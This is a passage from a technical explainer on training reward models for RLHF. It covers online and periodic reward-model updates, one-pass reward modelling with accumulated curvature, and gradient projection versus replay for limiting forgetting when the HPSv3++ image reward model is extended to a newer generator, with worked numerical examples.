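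The fixed policy is another plausible cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, built a similar agent for summarising Reddit posts. Its reward model was also an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, with online updates and a penalty on distance from the initial weights. When they reproduced the DeepMind agent, which left the policy fixed, the win rate stopped rising once the reward model had converged, which they attribute to the policy's limits. A plateau in the policy's results can therefore be mistaken for a reward model that has stopped learning.

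One example from the DeepMind experiments shows that a continuously updated reward model can correct an error. For one pair of responses, the judge preferred the first with a probability of 57.5%. The double Thompson sampling agent at times predicted less than 50%, but its ensemble remained uncertain, and after 40,000 comparisons its prediction was above 50%. The Boltzmann agent's final prediction was below 50%. The reward model helps choose its own training data, so a confident error may persist because the agent stops collecting comparisons that would expose it. Retraining the model from scratch on the same data would not supply those comparisons.

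### Resetting every 400 batches or updating after every one

The 2026 follow-up used Gemma models with about nine billion parameters and trained the policy along with the reward model. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the simulated judge was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data, and the experiments used about 200,000 training prompts. The researchers compared an offline method with periodic and online training, then added an ensemble to the online method to select informative pairs.

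| | Offline | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's starting weights | Initial checkpoint | Initial checkpoint at every refit | Weights from the previous batch |
| Data for each update | Fixed dataset | All comparisons so far | Latest 64 comparisons |
| Comparisons between updates | Not applicable | 25,600 | 64 |
| Updates within 200,000 comparisons | One training run | 7 | 3,125 |

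Periodic training resets the reward model after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons. If each refit makes one pass over all the data collected so far, the seven refits process about 717,000 comparisons. Online training processes a quarter as many by the same point, about 179,000. The saving is useful but modest because the periodic schedule refits so rarely.

Online training updates the existing reward model on each new batch with AdamW, so the model is warm-started thousands of times. With a constant learning rate and AdamW's running averages carried over between batches, this is equivalent to an ordinary one-epoch run without shuffling. This equivalence is a reason to expect warm starting to do less harm here than in the image classifiers, which made many passes over a small first dataset, though the model can still forget the early batches.

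Gradient clipping limits how far an unusual batch can move the reward model. If the gradient's norm exceeds a chosen limit, training scales the gradient down to that limit. This reduces the oversized steps that AdamW, with its state kept from earlier batches, would otherwise take when gradients suddenly grow. Clipping protects the model from a batch of 64 noisy labels, but it also slows correction when a batch exposes a real error.

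The agent that selects informative pairs of responses adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. In each pair, one network keeps its random initial weights, the other is trained, and their outputs are summed to give a score. If the fixed network scores response A 1.5 points above B but the comparisons support a gap of 0.5, the trained network can learn a correction of −1. The trained networks have learned no such corrections for responses unlike any in the data, so the 100 scores still disagree there. Dwaracherla and colleagues explained in 2020 that the design uses two networks because a single network would train slowly if its random initial weights were large enough to produce a wide range of predictions.

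For each prompt, the agent samples 16 responses from the current policy and sends the judge the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble. This is essentially the infomax rule, which did poorly later in the 2024 runs. It may work better here because an improving policy produces fewer poor responses, so fewer comparisons are wasted on them. In the summarisation experiments, Liu and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty produced better policies with the same number of comparisons than always comparing two responses with high predicted rewards.

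This design has a possible source of drift that the earlier one lacked. Training the ordinary reward score still updates the reward model's main network, although training the ensemble does not. Each update changes the inputs to all 200 small networks, so even those with fixed weights can score the same response differently in a later round.

### Keeping the policy from collapsing

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Lowering the learning rate can prevent this, but the models then learn less from each batch, which works against the aim of using few comparisons. Google DeepMind's researchers instead add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy.

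The policy learns through a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes the policy's weights in the direction

s × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and s is a signal that comes from the reward model. A positive s makes the response more likely and a negative s makes it less likely. If two responses receive signals of 0.3 and −0.3, for example, a nudge of 0.05 changes them to 0.35 and −0.25.

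In theory, the constant makes no difference on average if the current policy wrote every response. Probabilities must sum to one, so the constant's upward pushes on sampled responses cancel out over many samples. The constant's benefit presumably comes from the small samples and repeated updates of real training. The log-probability of a response can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero, so too many negative signals can do more damage than too many positive ones.

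The nudge has the same form as a shift in the reward model's offset. If s came directly from raw scores, raising every score by 0.05 would have the same effect as a nudge of 0.05, and raising every score by 0.5 would far outweigh the difference between the two responses in the example. If s depends only on the difference between their scores, the offset cancels. A team that updates its reward model after every batch should know which of these signals its policy receives, because it has no natural pause to normalise the scores.

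The collapse also makes warm starts harder to judge, because a falling win rate could come from the policy update, from a reward model that has drifted, or from the two reinforcing each other. Changing the policy's signal was enough to prevent the collapse, so the carried-over reward model was probably not the sole cause.

### The measured gain and the projected one

With the same number of comparisons, both periodic and plain online training achieved higher win rates than offline training. The agent that selected informative pairs did better still. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a measured gain in data efficiency of more than tenfold. The Weekly Salt notes that neither periodic nor plain online training matched this agent, so a good part of the gain came from the choice of pairs rather than the update schedule.

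The researchers also project that their method would need only 1 million comparisons to match offline training on 1 billion. This thousandfold gain comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rates and extending it. The curve is

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n comparisons, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b determines how quickly it approaches 100%.

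Setting the two curves equal shows how much the projection depends on b. If n₁ comparisons with the new method match n₂ offline, then n₂ is proportional to n₁ raised to the power of b₁/b₂. If the measured result is 20,000 comparisons matching 200,000, then reaching the projected result of 1 million matching 1 billion multiplies n₁ by 50 and n₂ by 5,000, which requires b₁/b₂ to be about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million comparisons would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

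The projection depends on the offline curve holding for datasets 5,000 times as large as the 200,000 comparisons in the measured match. The curve's formula also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, but every agent in the 2024 experiments appeared to level off. The Weekly Salt is also cautious about the projection and adds that the whole study relies on a single simulated judge. The tenfold result is much better supported, at least for that judge.

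### Why the comparison does not isolate the warm start

The comparison between periodic and online training is closer to a test of fresh against warm starts than anything in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the warm start. The online reward model keeps its weights, but it also updates 400 times as often. The policy also updates incrementally, so later comparisons come from a more recent policy and the two reward models train on different data. Any of these other differences could raise the win rate even if the inherited weights were slightly harmful.

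The headline result is even weaker evidence about resets, because the selecting agent reached the offline method's level before it had collected 20,000 comparisons, while periodic training does not refit its reward model until it has 25,600. A useful additional run would keep the periodic schedule but carry over the reward model's weights at each refit. Another would train a fresh reward model for one pass over the shuffled comparisons from an online run. If the fresh model and the online run's own reward model ranked new pairs equally well, the repeated warm starts would have done little harm to accuracy.

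Outside researchers would have trouble running these tests on the original system because the DeepMind team withholds key settings. With a warm start, small differences in the learning rate or clipping limit could determine whether training stays stable over thousands of updates.

The online schedule is also easier with simulated feedback than with people, because the simulated judge labels comparisons immediately and its standards never change. A team that receives human labels in weekly deliveries could still update its reward model 64 comparisons at a time, but the same policy would have generated all the responses in a delivery. The team would avoid retraining on old data but wouldn't get the fresher comparisons that may account for much of online training's advantage.

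## One-pass reward modelling

A team that updates its reward model after every batch has to decide how far each batch should move the weights. The standard method in theoretical work avoids this decision by refitting the model to all the comparisons so far. It uses maximum likelihood, finding the weights that make the judges' recorded choices most probable. No formula gives those weights directly, so an optimiser approaches them in repeated sweeps over the data. After t comparisons, an accurate refit takes on the order of log t sweeps, so its computation time grows as t log t.

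Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, replace the refit with an update that uses each comparison once and then discards it. Each update is a warm start from the previous estimate, and takes the same time and memory however many comparisons came before. They later published the work at NeurIPS as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*.

### Summarising old comparisons in a matrix

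The theory describes each pair of prompt x and response a by a list of d numbers, φ(x, a), called features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(x, a) = φ(x, a)ᵀθ\*, with d unknown weights θ\*. The features are known and fixed. They could come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, in which case θ\* corresponds to the scoring layer.

Judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) is the difference between two responses' features, a judge prefers a with probability σ(zᵀθ\*). The label y is 1 if the judge chose a and 0 otherwise. The loss on comparison t then has the gradient and curvature

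gₜ(θ) = (σ(zₜᵀθ) − yₜ) zₜ

Hₜ(θ) = σ(zₜᵀθ) (1 − σ(zₜᵀθ)) zₜzₜᵀ.

The curvature matrix Hₜ measures how much information the comparison provides about each direction in weight space. It is zero in directions where the two responses don't differ, and largest when the model assigns both outcomes equal probability.

The new estimate θ̃ₜ₊₁ is the θ, within a bounded set Θ, that minimises

gₜ(θ̃ₜ)ᵀθ + (1/2η) (θ − θ̃ₜ)ᵀ ℋ̃ₜ (θ − θ̃ₜ),

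where

ℋₜ = λI + H₁(θ̃₂) + … + Hₜ₋₁(θ̃ₜ)

ℋ̃ₜ = ℋₜ + ηHₜ(θ̃ₜ).

The term with gₜ moves the estimate towards the new label. The other term penalises movement away from the previous estimate, especially in directions that earlier comparisons have measured well. The constant λ sets the initial penalty for moving in any direction, and η sets the overall step size. This is a form of online mirror descent, which balances the latest gradient against a chosen measure of distance.

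The minimum has a simple formula. The new estimate is θ̃ₜ − η ℋ̃ₜ⁻¹ gₜ(θ̃ₜ) or, if that lies outside Θ, the nearest point in Θ, with distance measured by ℋ̃ₜ.

The update works without the old comparisons because a sum of parabolas is another parabola, and its lowest point and curvature determine its shape. The estimate θ̃ₜ records the lowest point and ℋₜ records the curvature. If the loss on each comparison were exactly a parabola and η were 1, the update would give the same answer as refitting to all the comparisons with a fixed penalty on large weights. The Bradley-Terry loss is only roughly a parabola, so the two answers differ somewhat.

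An earlier method kept the exact loss for the newest comparison and approximated only the older losses by parabolas. This more closely matched the true loss, but each comparison required several iterations to find the new minimum. Li and colleagues approximate the newest loss by a parabola too, which adds the term ηHₜ and removes the need for iteration.

Unlike an ordinary warm start, this update keeps the weights near the last checkpoint, but only if the team also carries over ℋₜ. Resetting the matrix between rounds would keep the old estimate but discard the record of how much evidence supported it.

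### A step size that depends on the evidence

For example, a model might have a single weight, a feature difference of 1 in every comparison, λ = 1 and η = 1. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to each outcome, the gradient has size 0.5 and each comparison adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the curvature. The first comparison moves the weight by 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. After 100 comparisons with probabilities near one half, the next one moves the weight by 0.5 / 26.25, or about 0.02. After 10,000, the step is about 0.0002.

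If a second feature doesn't vary until comparison 101, the accumulated curvature in its direction is still 1 at that point. Its weight then moves by 0.4, while the first feature's weight, after 100 comparisons, would move by only 0.02. If a chatbot's policy started writing code in round five, the reward model's weights on features that separate good code from bad could therefore change quickly without much effect on its scores for prose.

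Adam at a constant learning rate does not behave this way, because its average of squared gradients does not grow as comparisons accumulate. If every gradient has size 0.5, the ten-thousandth comparison can move a weight as far as an early one. A learning rate that decays with the number of steps shrinks for every weight at once. If it had fallen from 0.4 to 0.02 after 100 comparisons, the lower rate would apply even to a feature that had only just begun to vary.

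The curvature a comparison adds also depends on how predictable its label was. When the model separates two responses by 5 points, the comparison adds only 0.007. A hundred such comparisons raise the total curvature from 1 to about 1.7, so a label that contradicts the prediction would still move the weight by about 0.6. The model can therefore correct a confident error quickly, but a single mislabelled pair can also distort the weight more.

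### The guarantee and its assumptions

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds after every comparison:

(θ\* − θ̃ₜ)ᵀ ℋₜ (θ\* − θ̃ₜ) ≤ β̃ₜ², where β̃ₜ is of order √d × (log(t/δ))².

With one weight, this means the error is at most β̃ₜ / √ℋₜ. Apart from the logarithm, four times as much evidence halves this bound. The result bounds the error in the weights, so it limits errors in the scale of the scores as well as in their ranking. Under these assumptions, scale drift would fade as comparisons accumulated.

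The comparison with refitting depends on κ, the largest value of 1 / (σ(d)(1 − σ(d))) over all possible score gaps d. This expression is 4 for tied responses and about 150 for a gap of 5. The new error bound is smaller than the earlier one for maximum likelihood by a factor of at least √κ. Li and colleagues measured κ at about 172 during training, so √κ is about 13. But both bounds are upper limits, and they come from different proofs, so a one-pass estimate is not necessarily more accurate than a full refit.

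They derive three results for policies from this bound, where T is the number of comparisons:

- With a fixed dataset, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is small if the comparisons cover the features of responses that the best policy would write. The policy has to be cautious and prefer responses whose rewards the data determine well.
- If the algorithm can choose each comparison, it picks the pair whose feature difference is most uncertain under ℋₜ. The shortfall is then of order d√(κ/T), apart from logarithms.
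- If the algorithm learns while serving users, the total reward it loses is of order d√(κT), so the average loss per comparison falls as 1/√T. Both responses in each comparison count, so it can't show users a poor response just to learn from it.

The factor κ grows exponentially with the largest score gap. Raising that gap from 5 to 10 multiplies κ by about 147, and the second result would then require about 147 times as many comparisons to guarantee the same shortfall. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* identifies this exponential growth as a weakness of all earlier online RLHF algorithms, particularly for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are very one-sided. It proposes an algorithm whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. This reduces the number of labels needed, whereas one-pass updating mainly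 reduces the computation per label.

The constants in the proof are also impractical. If θ\* and every feature vector have length at most 1 and d is 4,096, the theorem sets η to about 2.3 and λ to about 1.1 million. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the curvature in any direction, so 30,000 comparisons would change the step sizes by less than 3%. The adaptive schedule in the worked example appears only with a much smaller λ, which the proof doesn't cover.

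A more basic assumption is that one fixed θ\* explains judges' choices for every possible response. The best reward model then stays the same when the policy changes, and new comparisons help only by measuring new directions. Ackermann and colleagues' argument for refitting depends on an imperfect fit, which this assumption rules out.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also excludes cyclic preferences, like those of the three judges in Munos and colleagues' example. Lee, Hong and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a matrix over the responses' features that can represent such cycles. Their results concern the policy's regret (the reward it loses while learning), not the computation needed to update a reward model.

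### Tests on Llama and Qwen reward models

Li and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from the open language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. With 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss sooner than maximum likelihood trained with SGD and was more accurate on held-out pairs. The result was the same for Llama on a second preference dataset.

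SGD is a weak baseline, since most teams train reward models with Adam or AdamW. When the researchers added Adam's running averages to both methods, the one-pass method stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin. They think the margin shrank because Adam already uses some information about curvature.

In another experiment, each method trained on only 6,400 comparisons, chosen either at random or by an active selection rule. The table gives training time and accuracy on held-out pairs.

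| Method | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama time (s) | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 4,876 | 67.4 ± 0.5 | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood, selected pairs | 69.8 ± 0.4 | 4,982 | 67.3 ± 0.4 | 4,701 |
| One pass, random pairs | 69.0 ± 0.6 | 1,456 | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 1,312 |
| One pass, selected pairs | 70.4 ± 0.3 | 1,489 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 1,325 |

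The one-pass method reached similar accuracy in about 30% of the time. With random pairs, it was about half a point less accurate on both models, which is within the stated variation. With selected pairs, it was 0.6 points more accurate on Llama and slightly less accurate on Qwen.

That saving is also far smaller than the theory suggests. With minibatches of 8, the 6,400 comparisons arrive in 800 batches. One sweep over all the data collected so far after each batch would process about 400 times as many comparisons as a single pass, yet maximum likelihood took only 3.3 to 3.6 times as long. Either the baseline did much less refitting than the theory describes, or other work, such as running the language model, took up most of the time for both methods.

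In a third experiment, which was closer to training in rounds, Li and colleagues divided the data into 20 parts and processed them in order. After each part, a small Llama policy wrote 64 responses and a separate reward model judged them. Li and colleagues then used new pairs of these responses to update both the policy and the reward model under test. Pairing the highest-scoring response with another high-scoring one earned more reward over the run than three simpler selection rules, whichever method trained the reward model. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about which pairs to compare. A team could measure forgetting by testing the final reward model on held-out pairs from the first part.

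### Approximations for a neural network

A team that trains only the scoring layer could use the exact update. With 4,096 features, the curvature matrix has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A standard formula updates its inverse after each comparison without inverting the whole matrix again. The matrix takes as much space as the feature differences from 4,096 comparisons, so storing it instead of those differences saves memory only once there are more than 4,096 comparisons.

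For training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, the matrix ℋ̃ₜ would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store. Li and colleagues therefore approximate the step v that solves ℋ̃ₜv = gₜ without building the matrix. They use three iterations of conjugate gradient, an algorithm that solves such equations by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and compute each product by differentiating the loss twice.

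This would still require the curvature of every old comparison, and the method has discarded them. The researchers use the curvature of the current loss instead and add a damping constant in every direction to stand in for the past:

λₜ = λ₀ × min(1, f(t/T)).

Here λ₀ is 0.8, T is the planned number of updates, and f is an increasing function, such as a linear one. This replaces the accumulated matrix with a single number that rises over time. The number is the same for well-measured and new directions, and the team must know T in advance.

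In the one-weight example, with η still 1, a straight line for f and 10,000 planned comparisons, the two versions give these steps:

| Comparisons so far | Step with accumulated curvature | Step with the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.48 |

A smaller η would scale down the last column, but the approximate step would still shrink only fourfold from the first row to the last, whereas the exact step shrinks about 95-fold. The approximation is closer to a schedule that decays with time. The Llama and Qwen results therefore support a fast optimiser that uses curvature, but they are weak evidence for the accumulated matrix, which in the theory protects old learning.

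Li and colleagues also simplify the choice of comparisons. Computing uncertainty exactly requires ℋₜ⁻¹, so they instead sample several responses and compare the ones with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Those responses probably differ in many features. However, a large difference in predicted reward also makes the judge's choice easier to predict, and a predictable choice adds little information. The rule raised the one-pass model's accuracy by 1.5 points on Llama and only 0.3 on Qwen.

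Some online algorithms may not need to estimate uncertainty. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy trained with a KL penalty can follow its current estimates, without the optimism or pessimism that earlier theories relied on.

### Why the proof needs fixed features

The proof tracks the distance between the estimate and θ\*, measured using the curvature matrix. It sums the changes in this distance over all comparisons, and the intermediate terms cancel. This requires θ\* and the meaning of each direction in the matrix to stay the same throughout.

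Training the features breaks both conditions. Suppose the response pairs in 100 comparisons differ only in one feature, so the matrix has a curvature of 26 in that direction and 1 in the direction of a second feature. Further training then changes the network so that the same pairs differ only in the second feature. The matrix keeps its old entries, so the next step along the second feature would be 0.4, although 100 comparisons should have reduced it to 0.02. Steps along the first feature would stay small even though it no longer distinguishes those pairs. Recalculating the matrix would require the old comparisons, which have been discarded.

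The loss is also no longer convex once the features can change, so an update may reach a different solution from a full refit. Li and colleagues leave changing features to future work. For now, the guarantee applies only to a linear scoring layer on a frozen language model. The small networks on frozen Gemini Nano features were similar, but they had hidden layers and so were not linear.

### When judges' preferences change

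Accumulated curvature keeps the steps small, which preserves what the reward model has learned but makes it slow to adapt if labelling instructions change or users come to prefer shorter answers. In the one-weight example, the estimate's distance from its new target shrinks in proportion to 1/ℋₜ. Moving halfway to the target therefore takes enough new comparisons to double the curvature, which is roughly as many as the model has already seen. After 10,000 comparisons, it needs about 10,000 more.

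Maximum likelihood on all the data has the same problem, because it gives old and new judgements equal weight. But a team that kept its comparisons could drop the outdated ones and refit, while a one-pass team that discarded them would have no record of which comparisons shaped the matrix. Stored labels have other uses, so a team might well keep them even if it trained in one pass.

A common remedy in online learning is to multiply the accumulated curvature by a constant slightly below 1 before each update, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. With a constant of 0.99, the curvature in the example levels off at about 25 and the step stays near 0.02. The model then moves halfway to a new target in about 69 comparisons, however long it has been training. But randomness in the labels keeps its estimate fluctuating by about 0.14 points around the correct value, whereas without this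 discounting the error is about 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons.

The right rate of forgetting depends on how quickly preferences change, which can't be determined from a reward model's errors on new comparisons alone. Those errors also rise when the policy produces unfamiliar responses, which require larger steps in new directions but no forgetting of old ones. Repeating a fixed set of comparisons in each labelling batch, much as Stiennon and colleagues did to check their labellers, would help to separate the two causes. If labellers' answers to the repeated comparisons stay the same, the team has little reason to discount its old comparisons.

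## An image reward model extended to newer image generators

The one-pass method protects old learning only while the network's features stay fixed. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a way to train a whole network on new comparisons while using old ones to limit forgetting. It extends HPSv3, a reward model that scores images generated from text prompts, to images from a newer generator. Training has two stages, and the first is one of the few reward model warm starts with separate accuracy figures for old and new comparisons.

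### What carries over

HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons of generated and real images (Ma et al., 2025, *HPSv3*). Its backbone, the large pretrained network beneath the scoring layers, was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that reads images as well as text. HPSv3++ uses the newer Qwen3-VL-8B instead, a change its developers call backbone migration.

The new backbone has larger internal layers, so the developers could not copy the old weights directly into it. They started instead from "an HPSv3 variant already adapted to the Qwen3-VL backbone". They do not explain the adaptation, but the obvious method is to train the new backbone on the old comparisons, which would be a fresh start. The first stage is then a warm start from that variant, and it reuses 285,000 old comparisons, about a quarter of the total that Ma and colleagues report.

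For the new dataset, Qwen-Image generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for aesthetic quality and once for how faithfully the image followed the prompt. Because each pair comes from a single generator, the differences are subtler than in many older datasets, which pair images from different generators that may differ greatly in quality.

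The original HPSv3 also helped filter the new labels. The developers discarded a label if both HPSv3 and a larger Qwen model disagreed with the annotator. This removes annotation errors, but also some cases where the old model most needed correcting, so the remaining labels probably conflict less with the old ones.

Direct fine-tuning would compute every update from the new comparisons alone. An update could help the model detect badly drawn hands but make it score the blurred images from older generators less accurately. The new data contain few such images, so the training loss would not show that those scores had worsened.

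### Removing the conflicting part of an update

At each step, the developers compute two gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss: g_new from a minibatch of new comparisons and g_ref from a minibatch of old ones. They then take the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, a small step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one, and they use g_new unchanged. If it is zero or negative, they replace g_new with

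g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) × g_ref.

For example, take a model with two weights, a new gradient of (1, −1) and a reference gradient of (0, 1). The inner product is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and the squared length of the reference gradient is 1, so

g_proj = (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0).

With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the original gradient would lower the new loss by about 0.2 and raise the old loss by about 0.1. Projecting the gradient to protect the old comparisons keeps the old loss about the same but halves the drop in the new loss to 0.1.

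The developers call this orthogonal gradient descent and cite *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019), but the original rule is different. It projects every new gradient, whether or not it conflicts, and uses stored gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. Once those gradients are stored, the method needs no old data, but its memory use grows with the number of gradients (*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, 2026). Each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and the model card (HPSv3++ Team, 2026) lists a weight file of 17.6 gigabytes. Storing 200 gradients, as in the original digit-recognition experiments, would take about 3.5 terabytes.

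HPSv3++ uses the rule from *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018). The rule compares the gradient on new data with the loss gradient from a random batch of old examples, and projects the new gradient only when the two conflict. It therefore still needs old comparisons, with their labels, throughout training.

Farajtabar and colleagues warn that a loss gradient carries little information about examples the network already fits well. This is true of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the reference gradient mostly reflects old comparisons that the model misranks or scores as nearly tied.

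Projection also protects only the average loss on the minibatch of old comparisons. The developers list a reference batch of two comparisons per GPU, or 16 across their eight GPUs, unless they accumulate it over several passes as they do the new batch. Suppose the gradient from these 16 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the average gradient over all old comparisons, and the rest is noise unrelated to the new gradient. Projection then removes only a quarter (0.5²) of the expected harm to the old comparisons as a whole.

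AdamW, which the developers use, can weaken the protection further because it rescales each weight's step separately. If the reference gradient is (1, 1), a step along a projected gradient of (2, −2) leaves the old loss unchanged. But if AdamW divides the first entry by 4 and the second by 1, the gradient becomes (0.5, −2), and stepping against it raises the old loss. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain SGD, which does not have this problem.

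### Accuracy before and after

The first stage makes one pass over 191,466 new comparisons, 100,463 about aesthetics and 91,003 about the prompt. With 64 comparisons per step, this takes about 3,000 steps. The learning rate re-warms mildly to 0.0000005 over the first 5% of steps and then stays constant. The developers train all the weights and clip the gradient's norm at 1. The stage takes about two hours on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.

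The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Old comparisons | New, aesthetics | New, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3, old backbone | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 variant, new backbone | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After the first stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |

The second and third rows share a backbone, so the difference between them comes from the first stage. That stage raised accuracy by 7.5 points on aesthetics and 12.4 on following the prompt, and lowered it by 1.1 on the old comparisons. The aesthetics gain over the original HPSv3 is close to zero, because the variant on the new backbone started 7.3 points lower.

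Part of that deficit may come from how the developers filtered the labels. Suppose HPSv3 agrees with 68 of 100 labels, and both automated judges disagree with 10. Dropping those 10 raises HPSv3's accuracy to 68 out of 90, or 75.6%, without changing the model. The test pairs went through the same filter, which probably favours the original HPSv3 over a variant that was not used for filtering.

The developers do not report results for direct fine-tuning or for joint training on old and new comparisons. Their results therefore show the effect of the first stage apart from the change of backbone, but not how much projection added to ordinary training on the new data. They say projection effectively prevented forgetting, but a run without it might also have lost only about a point, because the learning rate was half the lowest that Malik and colleagues tried for their reward models and the label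 filter had already removed some conflicts. The developers also do not report how often the two gradients conflicted. If the gradients rarely conflicted, most of the first stage was ordinary fine-tuning.

Direct fine-tuning from the same checkpoint would take about as much compute as the first stage, or 16 GPU-hours. Outside researchers would first have to recreate that checkpoint, because the model card lists only the final weights.

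Accuracy also doesn't reflect a large change in the scale of the scores. The developers measured how much scores varied among images for the same prompt, using 500 prompts per generator. For Qwen-Image, the standard deviation rose from 2.79 with the original HPSv3 to 5.63 after the first stage. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, it rose only from 3.53 to 3.65. They interpret a wide spread as a sign that the model has learned a generator's images well. But if policies train on raw scores, the wider spread roughly halves the effective KL penalty for the newer generator and leaves it almost unchanged for the older one, so rescaling all scores by a single factor could not correct both.

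The final HPSv3++ model reached 86.7% on the old comparisons, but the gain came from the second stage, which doesn't use projection. That stage trains parts of the network on new aesthetic labels and unlabelled images, and teaches it to rank images from different generators. The old dataset covers many generators, so much of the improvement may come from learning which generators produce better images.

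### Mixing in old comparisons instead

Replay is simpler. When each minibatch contains equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the update follows the average of the old and new gradients. The table extends the two-weight example, with a new gradient of (1, −1), a learning rate of 0.1 and three possible reference gradients.

| Reference gradient | Projection: new loss | Projection: old loss | Replay: new loss | Replay: old loss |
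|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | −0.100 | 0 | −0.095 | +0.005 |
| (0, 1) | −0.100 | 0 | −0.050 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | −0.100 | 0 | +0.050 | −0.300 |

Projection uses only the direction of the reference gradient, so its update is the same in all three cases. The replay update also depends on the gradient's size. Replay allows a little forgetting when the gradient from the old comparisons is small, but when it is large, replay repairs the model's judgements on those comparisons, even if those on the new ones get worse. Projection can stop the old loss from rising but never trains on the old comparisons directly.

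In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found that replay did better than projection. They trained networks on a series of image-classification tasks in a single pass. On CIFAR-100, replay beat the projection rule used in HPSv3++ by 1.7 points when the memory held one example per category, and by more than 5 points when it held 13. They attribute the gap to projection underfitting the stored examples. Repeated training on even these tiny memories improved accuracy on the old tasks. With equal batch sizes, the two methods need about the same amount of compute, since both calculate gradients on old and new examples.

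When tasks conflict strongly, either method preserves much more accuracy on earlier tasks than ordinary training does. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits under five successive scramblings of the pixels. Afterwards, its accuracy on the first scrambling was 60.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with their method, 85.5% with the rule used in HPSv3++ and 93.2% with joint training. Old and new image preferences probably overlap far more than scrambled digits do, so a reward model would lose less accuracy on the old preferences.

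### Penalising changes in old predictions

Another option is to store the model's earlier outputs on old examples and penalise any departure from them. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, add

α × (stored output − current output)²

to the loss, where α sets the strength of the penalty. They found this more effective than gradient-based methods when the categories stayed the same but the images changed, which resembles a reward model's move to a new generator.

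For a reward model, the stored output could be the gap between two images' scores. If the old gap was 2 points and training has reduced it to 1, the penalty pulls it back to 2 but no further, whereas replaying the label would keep widening it. The penalty therefore limits scale drift on the old pairs. Applying it to individual scores instead of gaps would also limit offset drift.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a 205-million-parameter language model on general web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematics. A KL penalty on changes in its predictions for the old text led to the least forgetting, and ordinary replay was only slightly worse.

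They also fine-tuned smaller models from English to Spanish at different learning rates, always stopping at the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but the number of steps grew in inverse proportion to the rate, and the benefit tapered off. When old text was mixed into each batch (replay), the models could learn quickly at a high rate without forgetting much. If reward models behave the same way, the low learning rate in HPSv3++ may account for some of the benefit credited to projection, and replay might have allowed a higher rate.

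The choice between ordinary replay and a penalty on changed predictions matters more when the original data are unavailable. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and used another model's training text in place of Llama's own. Ordinary replay of this text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn the substitute text as well. Using the same text to penalise changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated forgetting.

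A team that inherits a reward model without its comparisons could try something similar by generating images with older generators, recording the inherited model's scores and penalising changes in them. This requires no human labels. Projection and ordinary replay cannot work here because both require a record of which image won. But Marek and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 46 million parameters, none of them reward models. They also found that small models trained close to their capacity could not learn new text without losing some of the old, whatever the penalty.

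### When the old judgements were wrong

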